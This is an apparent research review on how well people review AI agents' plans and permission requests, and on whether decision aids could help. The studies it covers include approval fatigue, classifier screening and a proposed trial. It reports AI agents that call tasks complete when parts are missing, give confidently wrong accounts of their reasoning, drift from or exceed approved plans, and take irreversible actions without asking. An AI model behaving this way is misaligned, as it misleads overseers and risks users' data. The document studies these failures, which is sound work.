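Poor evidence limits decision aids more than a large number of options does. People understand less when they are shown more options, but developers can work around this by grouping the options, comparing them on one feature at a time, presenting separate decisions in turn, or letting patients remove the ones they don't want. Patients using aids built this way learned about as much as patients in other trials.

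All these methods depend on good evidence. A developer can't sort nine painkillers by how well they work unless someone has measured it, and a wrong figure can push a useless treatment to the top of the list. When outcomes are uncertain, shortening the list doesn't help a woman wondering whether a new kind of screening will save her life, or a man trying to plan for an illness he doesn't have. An aid can still explain the choice, make clear what nobody knows, and help people think about what they care about, but it can't show them which option is likely to give them that.

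This conclusion rests on comparisons between very different situations, because nobody seems to have run a trial that varies both the number of options and the quality of the evidence. Someone choosing a contraceptive is usually healthy and has time, whereas the relatives in intensive care were deciding for someone else in a crisis, and that alone might explain why the numbers didn't change their expectations. The good results with long lists are also mostly about what patients knew and how they felt. It is still unclear whether people pick a better option from twelve than they would from three.

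## How well people review plans written by AI agents

Without figures, the shopkeeper can only read the forty steps and judge them herself. Researchers have started to test how well people do this, mostly with paid online participants, and to study programmers, who review agents' work every day.

### What the reviewer sees

An agent of this kind usually starts by writing a numbered list of steps in ordinary language. The reviewer can approve the list, edit it or send it back. Once the work starts, the agent asks her narrower questions, such as whether it may run a particular command or change a particular file. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked permission by default for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

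Suppose step 12 of the shopkeeper's plan is "Export customer records and import them into the new account." The step doesn't mention the order history she most wants to keep, so she has to judge whether the agent understood her goal. She also has to judge whether the step will work, which depends on whether the new provider accepts files in the old provider's format. Finally, she has to consider side effects, since importing customers might send each of them a welcome email or cancel their subscriptions. To foresee a failed import or unwanted emails, she would need the knowledge of payment systems that she went to the agent for.

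*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an approver has to review as an expert would at every decision point, while keeping track of the whole plan and what the agent has already done. The paper complains that laws requiring human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, hardly consider whether people can manage it.

### Flawed plans that people trusted

The most detailed test of plan review is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could only watch. Three of the six plans had faults. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted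 the plan to produce the right result.

The table compares the 63 people who could only watch with the 60 who could edit the plan and check each action. The trust figures are for the watch-only group and were calculated from the study's published scores.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the agent's plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Right result, people only watching | Right result, people editing and checking |
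|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted the plans at about the same rate whether the plans always worked or never did. The currency task asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, which looks fine to anyone who isn't thinking about how the agent works. But the agent carried out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. A tutorial had taught participants this rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step in two, but only about one in eight of the people who could edit and check got the right result.

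He and colleagues counted a person's trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. All four groups averaged about 0.50. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50, because three were flawed. Letting people edit the plans didn't make them better at telling good ones from bad ones.

The score is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan earned only 3 out of 5, but the agent usually got the right result with it, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan earned full marks but nearly always failed, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request while carrying the plan out. A reviewer could therefore correctly approve that plan and still get the wrong trip. This was the only task in which checking each action clearly improved the result,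 and more than three-quarters of the people who checked each action still got a wrong result.

Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4. It made no clear difference to the credit card plan and lowered the average quality of the other four, including all three that had been perfect. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed. The agent got the right result 54% of the time when people only watched and 56% when they both edited and checked, a difference that could be due to chance. People who got involved also reported more mental effort. Those with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more but were no better at judging its plans.

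The participants had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Someone exchanging her own 10,000 euros would probably read the plan more slowly. A current model would also be unlikely to make the currency mistake. But better models don't necessarily make reviewing easier, because the remaining faults are likely to be harder to see, and a reviewer who has approved fifty good plans in a row has less reason to look for faults.

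### A puzzle with all the rules on the page

Participants in that experiment may have missed faults because they didn't fully understand the agent. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle that gave people everything they needed to check a plan. A robot with two grippers has to carry balls between rooms, and a plan is wrong if, for example, it has the robot leave a room it isn't in. Thirty people judged plans from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half of the plans were wrong, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and participants judged 76% of the plans correctly.

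They did better, at 88%, when they read an explanation first, but the explanation told them whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, what had gone wrong. The other 12% of answers were wrong even though people had just read the right one, so some people were probably not paying attention.

In another version, people chose a line of the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that point on. They judged only 69% of the plans correctly, and their average trust was 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for the plain version. Neither difference was statistically significant in such a small group. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may relax once they have had a chance to revise a plan, even though the same model writes the revision. The shopkeeper could easily relax too after asking for two changes to her forty steps.

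### Questions that make people stop and think

If people approve plans too readily, one remedy is to make them answer a question before they can go on. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people reviewing AI plans for writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. Each plan came with a finished draft. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or unnecessary steps.

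One group had to choose a step and work out what the AI had assumed in writing it. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, which the researchers used to check whether each person had found the planted error or, if the plan was sound, had recognized that.

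People who answered questions about assumptions were the least likely to accept a flawed plan, and people who answered "what if" questions were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that answering either type of question was better than answering none.

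Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants. Its results, in an appendix, seem to contradict the simple comparison.

| Group | Accuracy of feedback before adjustment | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | Highest | 33% |
| Both kinds of question | Second | 42% |
| No questions | Third | 52% |
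| "What if" questions | Lowest | 58% |

Taken at face value, the adjusted figures mean that assumption questions cut people's odds of judging a plan accurately by more than half, compared with having no questions. This difference is significant in one test in the appendix but not in another that corrects for multiple comparisons.

The order of the groups is exactly reversed, though, which suggests a mistake in labeling. The results for the tasks are reversed too, with people doing worse on the plans with planted errors before adjustment but better on them in the model. The appendix also describes the low figure for assumption questions as a reduction in wrong answers. The simplest explanation is that the model counted mistakes instead of correct answers, in which case assumption questions cut the error rate from 52% to 33%. Until Ghosh and colleagues confirm this, their study supports asking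 about assumptions rather than "what if", but it isn't good evidence that either question is better than none.

Interviews with another 12 people help explain why assumption questions might work. One participant skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information missing from the source material. People also seem to need prompting to read plans. Only four of the 12 started with the plan, while five went straight to the draft and three looked at the plan only when they needed it.

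The shopkeeper couldn't start with the draft, because her plan won't have a result until the agent has changed her store. She would also be checking a plan from a newer model than GPT-4o, which wrote the plans that Ghosh and colleagues used. There seem to be no published experiments in which people review plans from the leading models of late 2026. The best recent evidence comes from people who use such models at work.

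### How programmers use plans

Programmers spend a lot of effort on plans. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Many of them drafted plans with the agent, asked it to justify its choices, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They would rather fix a misunderstanding in a plan than in a thousand lines of finished code.

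Some developers then relied on the plan instead of checking what the agent did. One developer described reading the plan and objecting if something was wrong, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Few developers watched the agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

This shortcut works only if agents follow their plans, and they don't always. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects and analyzed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. Developers described agents that changed the criteria for success along the way, added work nobody had asked for, and built on their own earlier assumptions until the project drifted from the plan. Similarly, the trip to Japan in the experiment by He and colleagues failed because the agent went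 wrong while carrying out a good plan.

Park and colleagues also found that a plan can't contain everything the developer wants. One participant said the agent compresses some of their intentions and guesses at others, and that these gaps "only become visible" in the finished work. Joan, too, learned what she wanted only when she saw the figures. A list of steps gives a person much less to react to than a finished product.

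Some developers have the agent ask them about missing details before it writes the plan. Others have a second AI model criticize the first one's plan, and the two go back and forth until they agree. These developers believe careful planning saves them work later, and they may well be right, but neither study of these practices measured how often the plans still contained mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One said that when the agent used an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, but admitted they were no judge of the language. These were skilled programmers working slightly outside their own area. The shopkeeper would be much further outside hers, so her approval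 would probably add less protection than theirs.

### Approving one action after another

Reading a plan is a single task, but permission requests can go on all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this causes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cited an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

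A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 in 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous. According to the software site Hyrax's account of Anthropic's announcement, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which decides whether each command is safe, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

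Anthropic had a reason to publish this comparison, because it was then making automatic approval the default for many customers, and Anthropic says people get more work done with it. The testers may also have been less careful than someone whose own files were at risk. But neither problem easily explains the decline during a session, because both would have affected the early requests too. Unless the later commands were harder to recognize, people got worse at reviewing as they did more of it.

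Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of permission requests, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through the requests. That is plausible, since a plan arrives once, at a natural stopping point, and describes the whole job. But a rejection doesn't always mean the developer found a mistake, because developers often send plans back several times while they work out what they want. We can't tell how well they review plans without knowing how many of the rejected and approved plans were flawed. The rejection rate does suggest that people use plans to correct misunderstandings of their goals, which the experiments could hardly test because the researchers set the goals.

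Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they supervise agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Thirty-six percent said this about letting an agent use the internet or outside services, and 21% about letting it read passwords or other sensitive files. This can be sensible for familiar, harmless actions, but reading sensitive files is rarely one of them.

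Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully weren't clearly more careful about agents' actions. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer can return to code later, but an action may leave no trace in the code, so the developer has to predict its side effects in the middle of doing something else.

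Hearing about problems with agents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully.

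The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. It can't show what caused the habits. Admitting to careless approval is a little embarrassing, though, so the true rates are probably higher than reported.

Developers do notice when an agent is going in the wrong direction. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Risky commands may be less common than these other problems, but the difference also fits with people being better at recognizing what they don't want than at predicting harm.

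Mitchell and colleagues think people will get worse at all of this with time. They draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with only the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them for those. Most of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers, so the two papers aren't fully independent. But Wu and colleagues found that half of their respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and someone who does this regularly will understand less and less of the project.

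### What agents leave out of their reports

A reviewer who misses a problem in the plan might still catch it afterward if the agent's report mentions it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had similar trouble with agents' explanations of their own work. One estimated that around 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something but still sounded confident.

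None of this requires an agent to be deceptive. An agent may not detect that a step failed, or may lose track of an instruction during a long job. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents' stated reasoning didn't match what had driven their actions, and to reports that concealed failures. Whatever the cause, a short, confident report of a finished job looks the same to the reviewer whether or not the agent skipped something.

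Programmers can get around this by checking something other than the report. They can compare the old and new versions of the code. Developers in the survey who did so were also less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close review. Programmers can also run tests, although a test catches only the failures somebody thought to test for. Finally, they can read a record of everything the agent did, but only 20% of the developers said they kept or checked such records.

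The shopkeeper could check whether payments work by placing a test order and asking for a refund. She would be much less likely to notice that the import had dropped 300 old orders. If the agent's report doesn't mention them, she may find out only when a customer asks about one.

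## Whether decision aids could support approval of AI plans

The shopkeeper might have noticed the missing orders before approving a plan if she had seen two ways of moving her store side by side, with a row for "old orders kept". A decision aid would give her that row, but someone would still have to fill it in correctly, which is hard for a larger job.

Suppose Nadia, a manager at a company that sells spare parts, asks an AI agent to move the company's customer and order records to a new database. The agent returns a plan with ten steps: back up the old database, design the new tables, convert the records to the new format, copy them across, compare the copies, update the website, switch live orders to the new database, watch for errors, rebuild the monthly reports, and delete the old database. There are three sensible ways to do each step, but the agent has picked one for each, and Nadia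 sees only those.

### Three plans out of 59,049

An aid would compare Nadia's plan with some alternatives. If a plan has ten steps and each can be done in three ways, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans, so an aid that compares three of them shows about 0.005% of the total. Reading them all at one a minute, without a break, would take her 41 days.

That figure is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the plans differ only in details that don't affect Nadia, such as which program copies the files, and some combinations wouldn't work at all. Joan's grid didn't list every surgeon, hospital and date either. Three plans are enough if they differ in the ways Nadia cares about.

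The agent would choose the three options, and its own plan would be one of them. It could easily set that plan beside two weaker ones it had already rejected, without intending to mislead. The list might also leave out the option of keeping the old database. IPDAS requires aids to include doing nothing where that is relevant, and this rule applies equally to AI plans.

People seldom think of the alternatives on their own. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent how much aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent's price matches the website, so she approves the purchase. She has to pay more at the door because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

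Their experiment tested whether seeing alternatives helps. It gave 48 people with some statistical training an AI agent's answers to questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results that ran from negative to positive. Every participant saw a single extreme result for one question, and either three or nine results side by side for the other. When people saw several results, they moved their estimates much less toward the extremes, but they took over two minutes longer and found the task harder. Nine results had little advantage over three. When asked what they would try next, only six people suggested a specific alternative method.

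The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked the most misleading result for the single display. They also had all nine results, so they could choose a good set of three (the lowest, middle and highest), but nobody can carry out 59,049 database moves to find out which three plans represent the rest.

### Two steps that are hard to undo

Nadia may not need to compare whole plans. If the agent copies the records incorrectly, it can start again from the backup. Switching live orders to the new database is harder to reverse, because new orders then exist only there. Deleting the old database is permanent. If those are the only two steps she can't easily reverse, the aid can present two decisions in turn, each with three options.

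| Decision | Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching live orders | Everything in one night | Quick and cheap | A fault affects every customer |
| | One region at a time | A fault affects few customers at first | Staff use two systems for weeks |
| | Both databases in parallel for a month | The company can go back without losing orders | Costs the most, and the two copies may disagree |
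| The old database | Delete it at once | No storage costs and less personal data to protect | Any record the agent missed is gone |
| | Keep a read-only copy for a year | Staff can recover missed records | Some cost and security risk |
| | Keep it indefinitely | Nothing is ever lost | May break rules on deleting personal data |

Nadia now compares six options, three at a time. Women choosing drugs after breast surgery understood the figures better when they made one decision at a time. Nadia's two answers still leave 6,561 possible plans, and she lets the agent choose among them.

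This works less well if the steps affect each other. Suppose the agent's conversion cuts off any address longer than 50 characters. Someone can recover the full addresses while the old database exists, so the conversion seems harmless, but deleting that database makes the loss permanent. Running both databases in parallel, on the other hand, makes the switch reversible for a month. So whether a step can be undone depends partly on what Nadia chooses, and the aid should present the year-long copy as protection against mistakes in every earlier step.

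### Who decides which steps need approval

The agent knows the plan best, but agents are unreliable at judging when to ask. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, such as whether a file was moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Models were 17 to 63 percentage points less willing to go ahead when the action was irreversible, depending on the model. But every model stopped to ask less often when it did the task itself than when it only judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Nadia's agent could therefore label the deletion as irreversible in her aid and later delete the database without asking her.

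Nadia could set the rules herself, but this has worked poorly too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved each action, and another left the checking to a model. The third group wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action.

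Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rules, which only postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went through, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked. The three systems differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

The best answer seems to be a list of steps written in advance by someone who knows databases. Three of the models that Pochampally tested scored at least 97% when a written policy settled what to do, so the weakness lies in judging unclear cases. Software outside the agent should enforce the list. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends keeping such boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The agent could add steps to the list but not remove any. A general list still won't mention cut-off addresses, so someone has to go through the plan and ask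 which mistakes would be permanent.

Researchers, officials and AI company staff who met in Singapore in May 2026 made a similar proposal for overseeing agents in general. They recommended that people approve actions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and that companies relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable. They based this largely on what companies already do and on government guidance, with little testing of whether reviewers catch more mistakes this way. Relaxing approval for reliable agents would also work badly in Nadia's case. A company may change its main database once in ten years, so an agent with a perfect record on her spreadsheets could have no experience of a database change, where a mistake could ruin her.

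### Evidence and probabilities for a new plan

Nadia's plan is as untested as the shopkeeper's, but evidence is easier to find for a single step of it. Many companies have switched databases, either overnight or in stages, and if someone collected their records, one aid could help all later companies choose how to switch. Such an aid would be the closest match to an ordinary decision aid, because the same few options come up each time.

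An agent can also rehearse on a copy, which a surgeon can't do with Joan. It can convert a duplicate of the company's records, count how many arrive, and include the result in the aid. This rehearsal won't show how the website will handle real customers, but it is better evidence about Nadia's data than any figure from another company.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a medical agent that can only choose from lists, such as the tests it may order or the diagnoses it may give. At each step it gives a probability for every option, and fixed rules turn these probabilities into actions. The fixed options and good records let a reviewer see what the agent considered and run the case again without a particular test result.

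On past records of 546 emergency admissions, the agent's diagnosis matched the one in the patient's record 86.5% of the time. This rose to 98.5% in the half of cases where the agent was most confident. Bao and colleagues traced each of the four mistakes in that half to a single imaging report.

Two features of Decision2Care would be hard to copy for Nadia. Its designers could check every answer against a diagnosis a hospital had already recorded, and the lists of tests and diagnoses existed before the agent did. A fixed list also can't help when the right option isn't on it. Nobody has studied whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see the agent's record.

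Even without a track record, Nadia's agent can estimate its own chance of success, but she shouldn't take the number at face value. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work brought its estimates closest to the truth.

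Whoever runs the agent can correct for overconfidence by comparing its forecasts with results. If plans that the agent gave a 77% chance of success have worked 22% of the time, the aid should show 22%. This correction requires many finished tasks similar to Nadia's, so it will be possible much sooner for common tasks than for rare ones.

Probabilities for separate steps can mislead even if each one is right. Ten independent steps that each have a 95% chance of working have only about a 60% chance of all working (0.95¹⁰). Someone who saw "95%" beside every step would probably think the plan was safe. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes a more useful number, in which the agent estimates at each step the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. If that number fell while the agent was copying records, Nadia could stop before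 the switch. But she would also need separate figures for different failures, since finishing a week late and losing the customer list both count as failure.

### Finding out what Nadia wants

The values exercise seems to carry over well. Nadia may not understand file formats, but she knows whether she would rather close the website for a night or pay for a month of running two databases.

People often leave such trade-offs out of their requests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, give the example of a traveler who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper. They tested AI agents on travel plans for simulated users with hidden preferences. When the planner followed the original request, it produced a plan acceptable to the user 12% of the time. Adding one such trade-off to the request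 raised this to 55%.

The agents were bad at discovering these trade-offs. They mostly asked users about their preferences, and their revised requests allowed at most 32% of the acceptable plans. Showing users concrete plans and asking for their reactions worked better than asking questions. With the same model and amount of feedback, this approach scored 9.7 points higher on a 100-point measure that rewards allowing acceptable plans and excluding the rest.

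The result may be weaker in practice. Zhang and colleagues built a trade-off into every case, so there was always one to find. They also used simulated users, although in a check with 20 people, individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time.

People may also like being asked about their goals even when it doesn't improve the result. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a planning mode for an AI agent in Excel. The agent asks questions, then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps that the user can edit or carry out in part. In a study with 24 people, users preferred it to the ordinary agent and needed fewer rounds of correction, but the spreadsheets were about equally good. The tasks were open-ended and easy to redo, though, so there was less harm for careful planning to prevent than there would be in moving a database.

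Nadia could go further and approve goals instead of steps, much as Muriel Gillick proposed for patients. She might require that every order from the past seven years reaches the new database and that the website is never down for more than four hours. She can judge whether these are the right goals, and someone can check the first by counting records before the agent deletes anything. This is the most promising use of her time because it relies only on what she knows.

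It misses any goal that nobody thinks to write down. The teacher didn't say where her pupils lived because it didn't occur to her that the price would depend on it. Approving a goal also doesn't mean approving every way of reaching it, so Nadia still needs limits on what the agent may delete, spend or send.

Joan was choosing for her own body, but Nadia's choice also affects the customers whose names and addresses are in the database, so their goals count too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent covers people who are affected by an agent's actions but have never dealt with it. Privacy law is part of the answer for Nadia, because it limits how long she can keep the old copy, whatever she prefers.

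### Questions, pauses and changes of plan

A conversation is the easiest part to supply, because Nadia can ask the agent at any hour what happens to an order placed during the switch. But unlike a surgeon, who didn't design the operations a patient asks about, the agent would be answering questions about its own plan. It may well answer honestly and still repeat the assumption that caused the problem.

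Some reviewers also want to talk to other people. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups in workshops to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is under 15 seconds each. Most tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They said they needed a clear role, some understanding of how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other reviewers. An hour with someone who has moved a database before might help Nadia more than another page of explanation.

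The conversation can also continue while the agent works. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work at intervals with checking it only at the end. Of 48 people, 81% preferred the intervals, and tasks took 13.5% less time because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them. Zhou and colleagues place the pauses by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work. That calculation doesn't cover deleting a database, which no amount of extra time can undo, so the agent has to pause before that step however long the check takes.

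*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The paper's agent, also called Hedwig, uses a developer's earlier approvals and refusals to learn when to ask. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, it paused for all four changes that an AI judge marked as needing review, and for two others. Claude Code, following written instructions, paused for two of the four.

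Shukla and colleagues haven't tested Hedwig with real users, and it doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. They also warn that it might behave differently on riskier jobs such as data migrations, the kind of job Nadia needs done. If a tired developer approves everything, an agent that learns from approvals will also learn to ask less often, just when its user has stopped checking.

Plans also change after approval. If the new database rejects the converted records, the agent has to find another way, and Nadia's earlier approval may not apply to the new plan. The interface in *Plover* (2026) shows the current plan beside the proposed one, with a short summary of the steps that differ. That seems a sensible use of a comparison, since Nadia would have to read only the changes, but she could easily miss an unchanged step that the new plan has made dangerous.

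### Who checks the aid

The IPDAS criteria partly apply to AI plans. An aid for Nadia could state the decision, describe benefits and harms in a balanced way, cite its sources and give its date. The funding criterion needs to be changed to require the aid to disclose whether the company selling the agent or the new database also produced the aid.

Washington State certifies each decision aid individually, which won't work if a computer writes a new aid for every reader, but an outside body could certify the program that writes them. That body could give the program a few hundred plans with known faults and publish how many of those faults are mentioned in the aids. This figure would be more useful than a score for layout and citations to a reader who can't check the content herself.

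It would also help to have a second AI system write the aid from Nadia's request, the test run and the company's records, without seeing the planner's reasons for its choices. The second system would have no plan to defend, and it might list options that the planner had dropped. The two systems could still share blind spots, especially if they came from the same developer, so Nadia shouldn't treat their agreement as proof. The second system needs access to the evidence itself, because an aid based only on the planner's summary will repeat the summary's errors.

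### Could AI write an aid for every plan?

The argument for using decision aids to help people review AI plans is that AI systems can write the aids quickly. A team of researchers can spend months on a patient decision aid because thousands of patients will use it, but nobody would do that for a plan that one manager will read once. An AI system can draft an aid in minutes, compare several plans, and reword the explanation for a reader who doesn't know what a table is. It can also ask about the reader's goals and redo the comparison based on the answers. On this view, the decision aids in Cochrane's review covered only 71 decisions because people had to write them, and AI removes that limit.

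But Joan's grid also depended on trials that took twenty years, and writing faster doesn't produce trial results any sooner. Without those results, an AI system can still fill the same grid with numbers that look just as reliable. Rehearsals and forecasts scored against results can supply some evidence, but rehearsals require a copy of the data, and scored forecasts require many similar past jobs. Nadia can have both for her conversion step, but a manager asking an agent to negotiate a merger might have neither.

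A more basic difference is that Joan's doctors had already ruled out the bad treatments, whereas Nadia, like the shopkeeper, also has to notice if a plan is broken. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who uses an agent has to pursue a goal while also judging whether the agent's steps are accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. If an aid shows Nadia three plans, she has to check all three for faults.

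People are not good at noticing such faults even in work they can inspect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, because they had run general checks that couldn't have revealed it.

Comparing plans could help Nadia notice faults if the plans disagree. Suppose one plan copies 410,000 records and another copies 395,000. She doesn't need to understand databases to ask about the missing 15,000. Alternatives seem to have helped in this way in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where people trusted a result less once they saw that others were possible. Comparing won't help if all three plans cut off long addresses, and a shared fault like that is quite likely if the same model wrote them all.

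AI could probably produce useful aids for many plans, as long as someone else has already checked the options. Automated tests and a separate reviewer can do some of that checking before Nadia sees anything, which would put her much closer to Joan's position. Without that check, a clear and balanced comparison might make her more confident in a bad plan.

### An experiment

No published trial seems to have tested a complete decision aid for approving an AI agent's plan. The studies above each tested one part, usually with a few dozen people, and several used simulated users or work that was easy to redo. A useful trial would recruit people like Nadia, who run or manage small companies and aren't programmers. Each participant would review eight plans written by a current model for jobs such as moving a database or changing payroll provider. Four of the plans would contain one planted error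 each, and the rest would be sound.

The trial would assign people at random to one of three groups:

- a plain summary of the plan, about as long as the aid and containing the same facts
- a decision aid written by the agent that wrote the plan
- a decision aid written by a separate AI system with access to the test run and the company's records

Both aids would present the plan's irreversible steps as short choices, give rehearsal results and ask about goals. The summary has to contain the same facts as the planner's aid, because decision aids have often looked good in trials where the comparison group got very little information. The separate system's aid can include any extra facts it finds, because they are part of what the trial is testing.

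The planted errors should be of different kinds, because some are much easier to see than others. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a diagram of an agent's work helped more clearly with mistakes in the order and use of steps than with a mistake in the content, such as treating a fictional place as European. The test cases for software agents in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) include omitted requirements and substitutions that change the meaning of the work, and both would suit this trial.

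| Planted error | Example in Nadia's plan |
|---|---|
| Missing step | The agent deletes the old database without comparing the copies |
| Wrong detail | The conversion cuts off long addresses |
| Conflict with a stated goal | The agent copies two years of orders when the company needs seven |
| Missing option | None of the three ways to switch lets the company go back |

The main score would be the percentage of flawed plans a person rejects or corrects, minus the percentage of sound plans they reject. Someone who catches 60% of the flawed plans and rejects 20% of the sound ones scores 40. Approving everything or rejecting everything scores 0. If people caught about half of the flawed plans and rejected a fifth of the sound ones, the trial would need at least 160 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. It would need more if some people are much better reviewers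 than others.

The researchers should also record time and confidence, but neither can replace the main score. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

A second score would measure whether the approved plan fits the person's goals. The researchers would give everyone the same goals, so that they would know which option fits best, and check whether each person chose it. A smaller group should review 40 plans instead of eight, since the aid might stop working once people get used to it.

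Judging by the medical trials, the aids would probably do more to help people make choices that match their goals than to help them catch errors. If people caught more errors with the separate system's aid than with the summary, but not with the planner's own aid, the benefit would come from the independent check, and companies should pay for that before a better layout. If neither aid helped people catch more errors, people like Nadia should see options only after something else has tested them.
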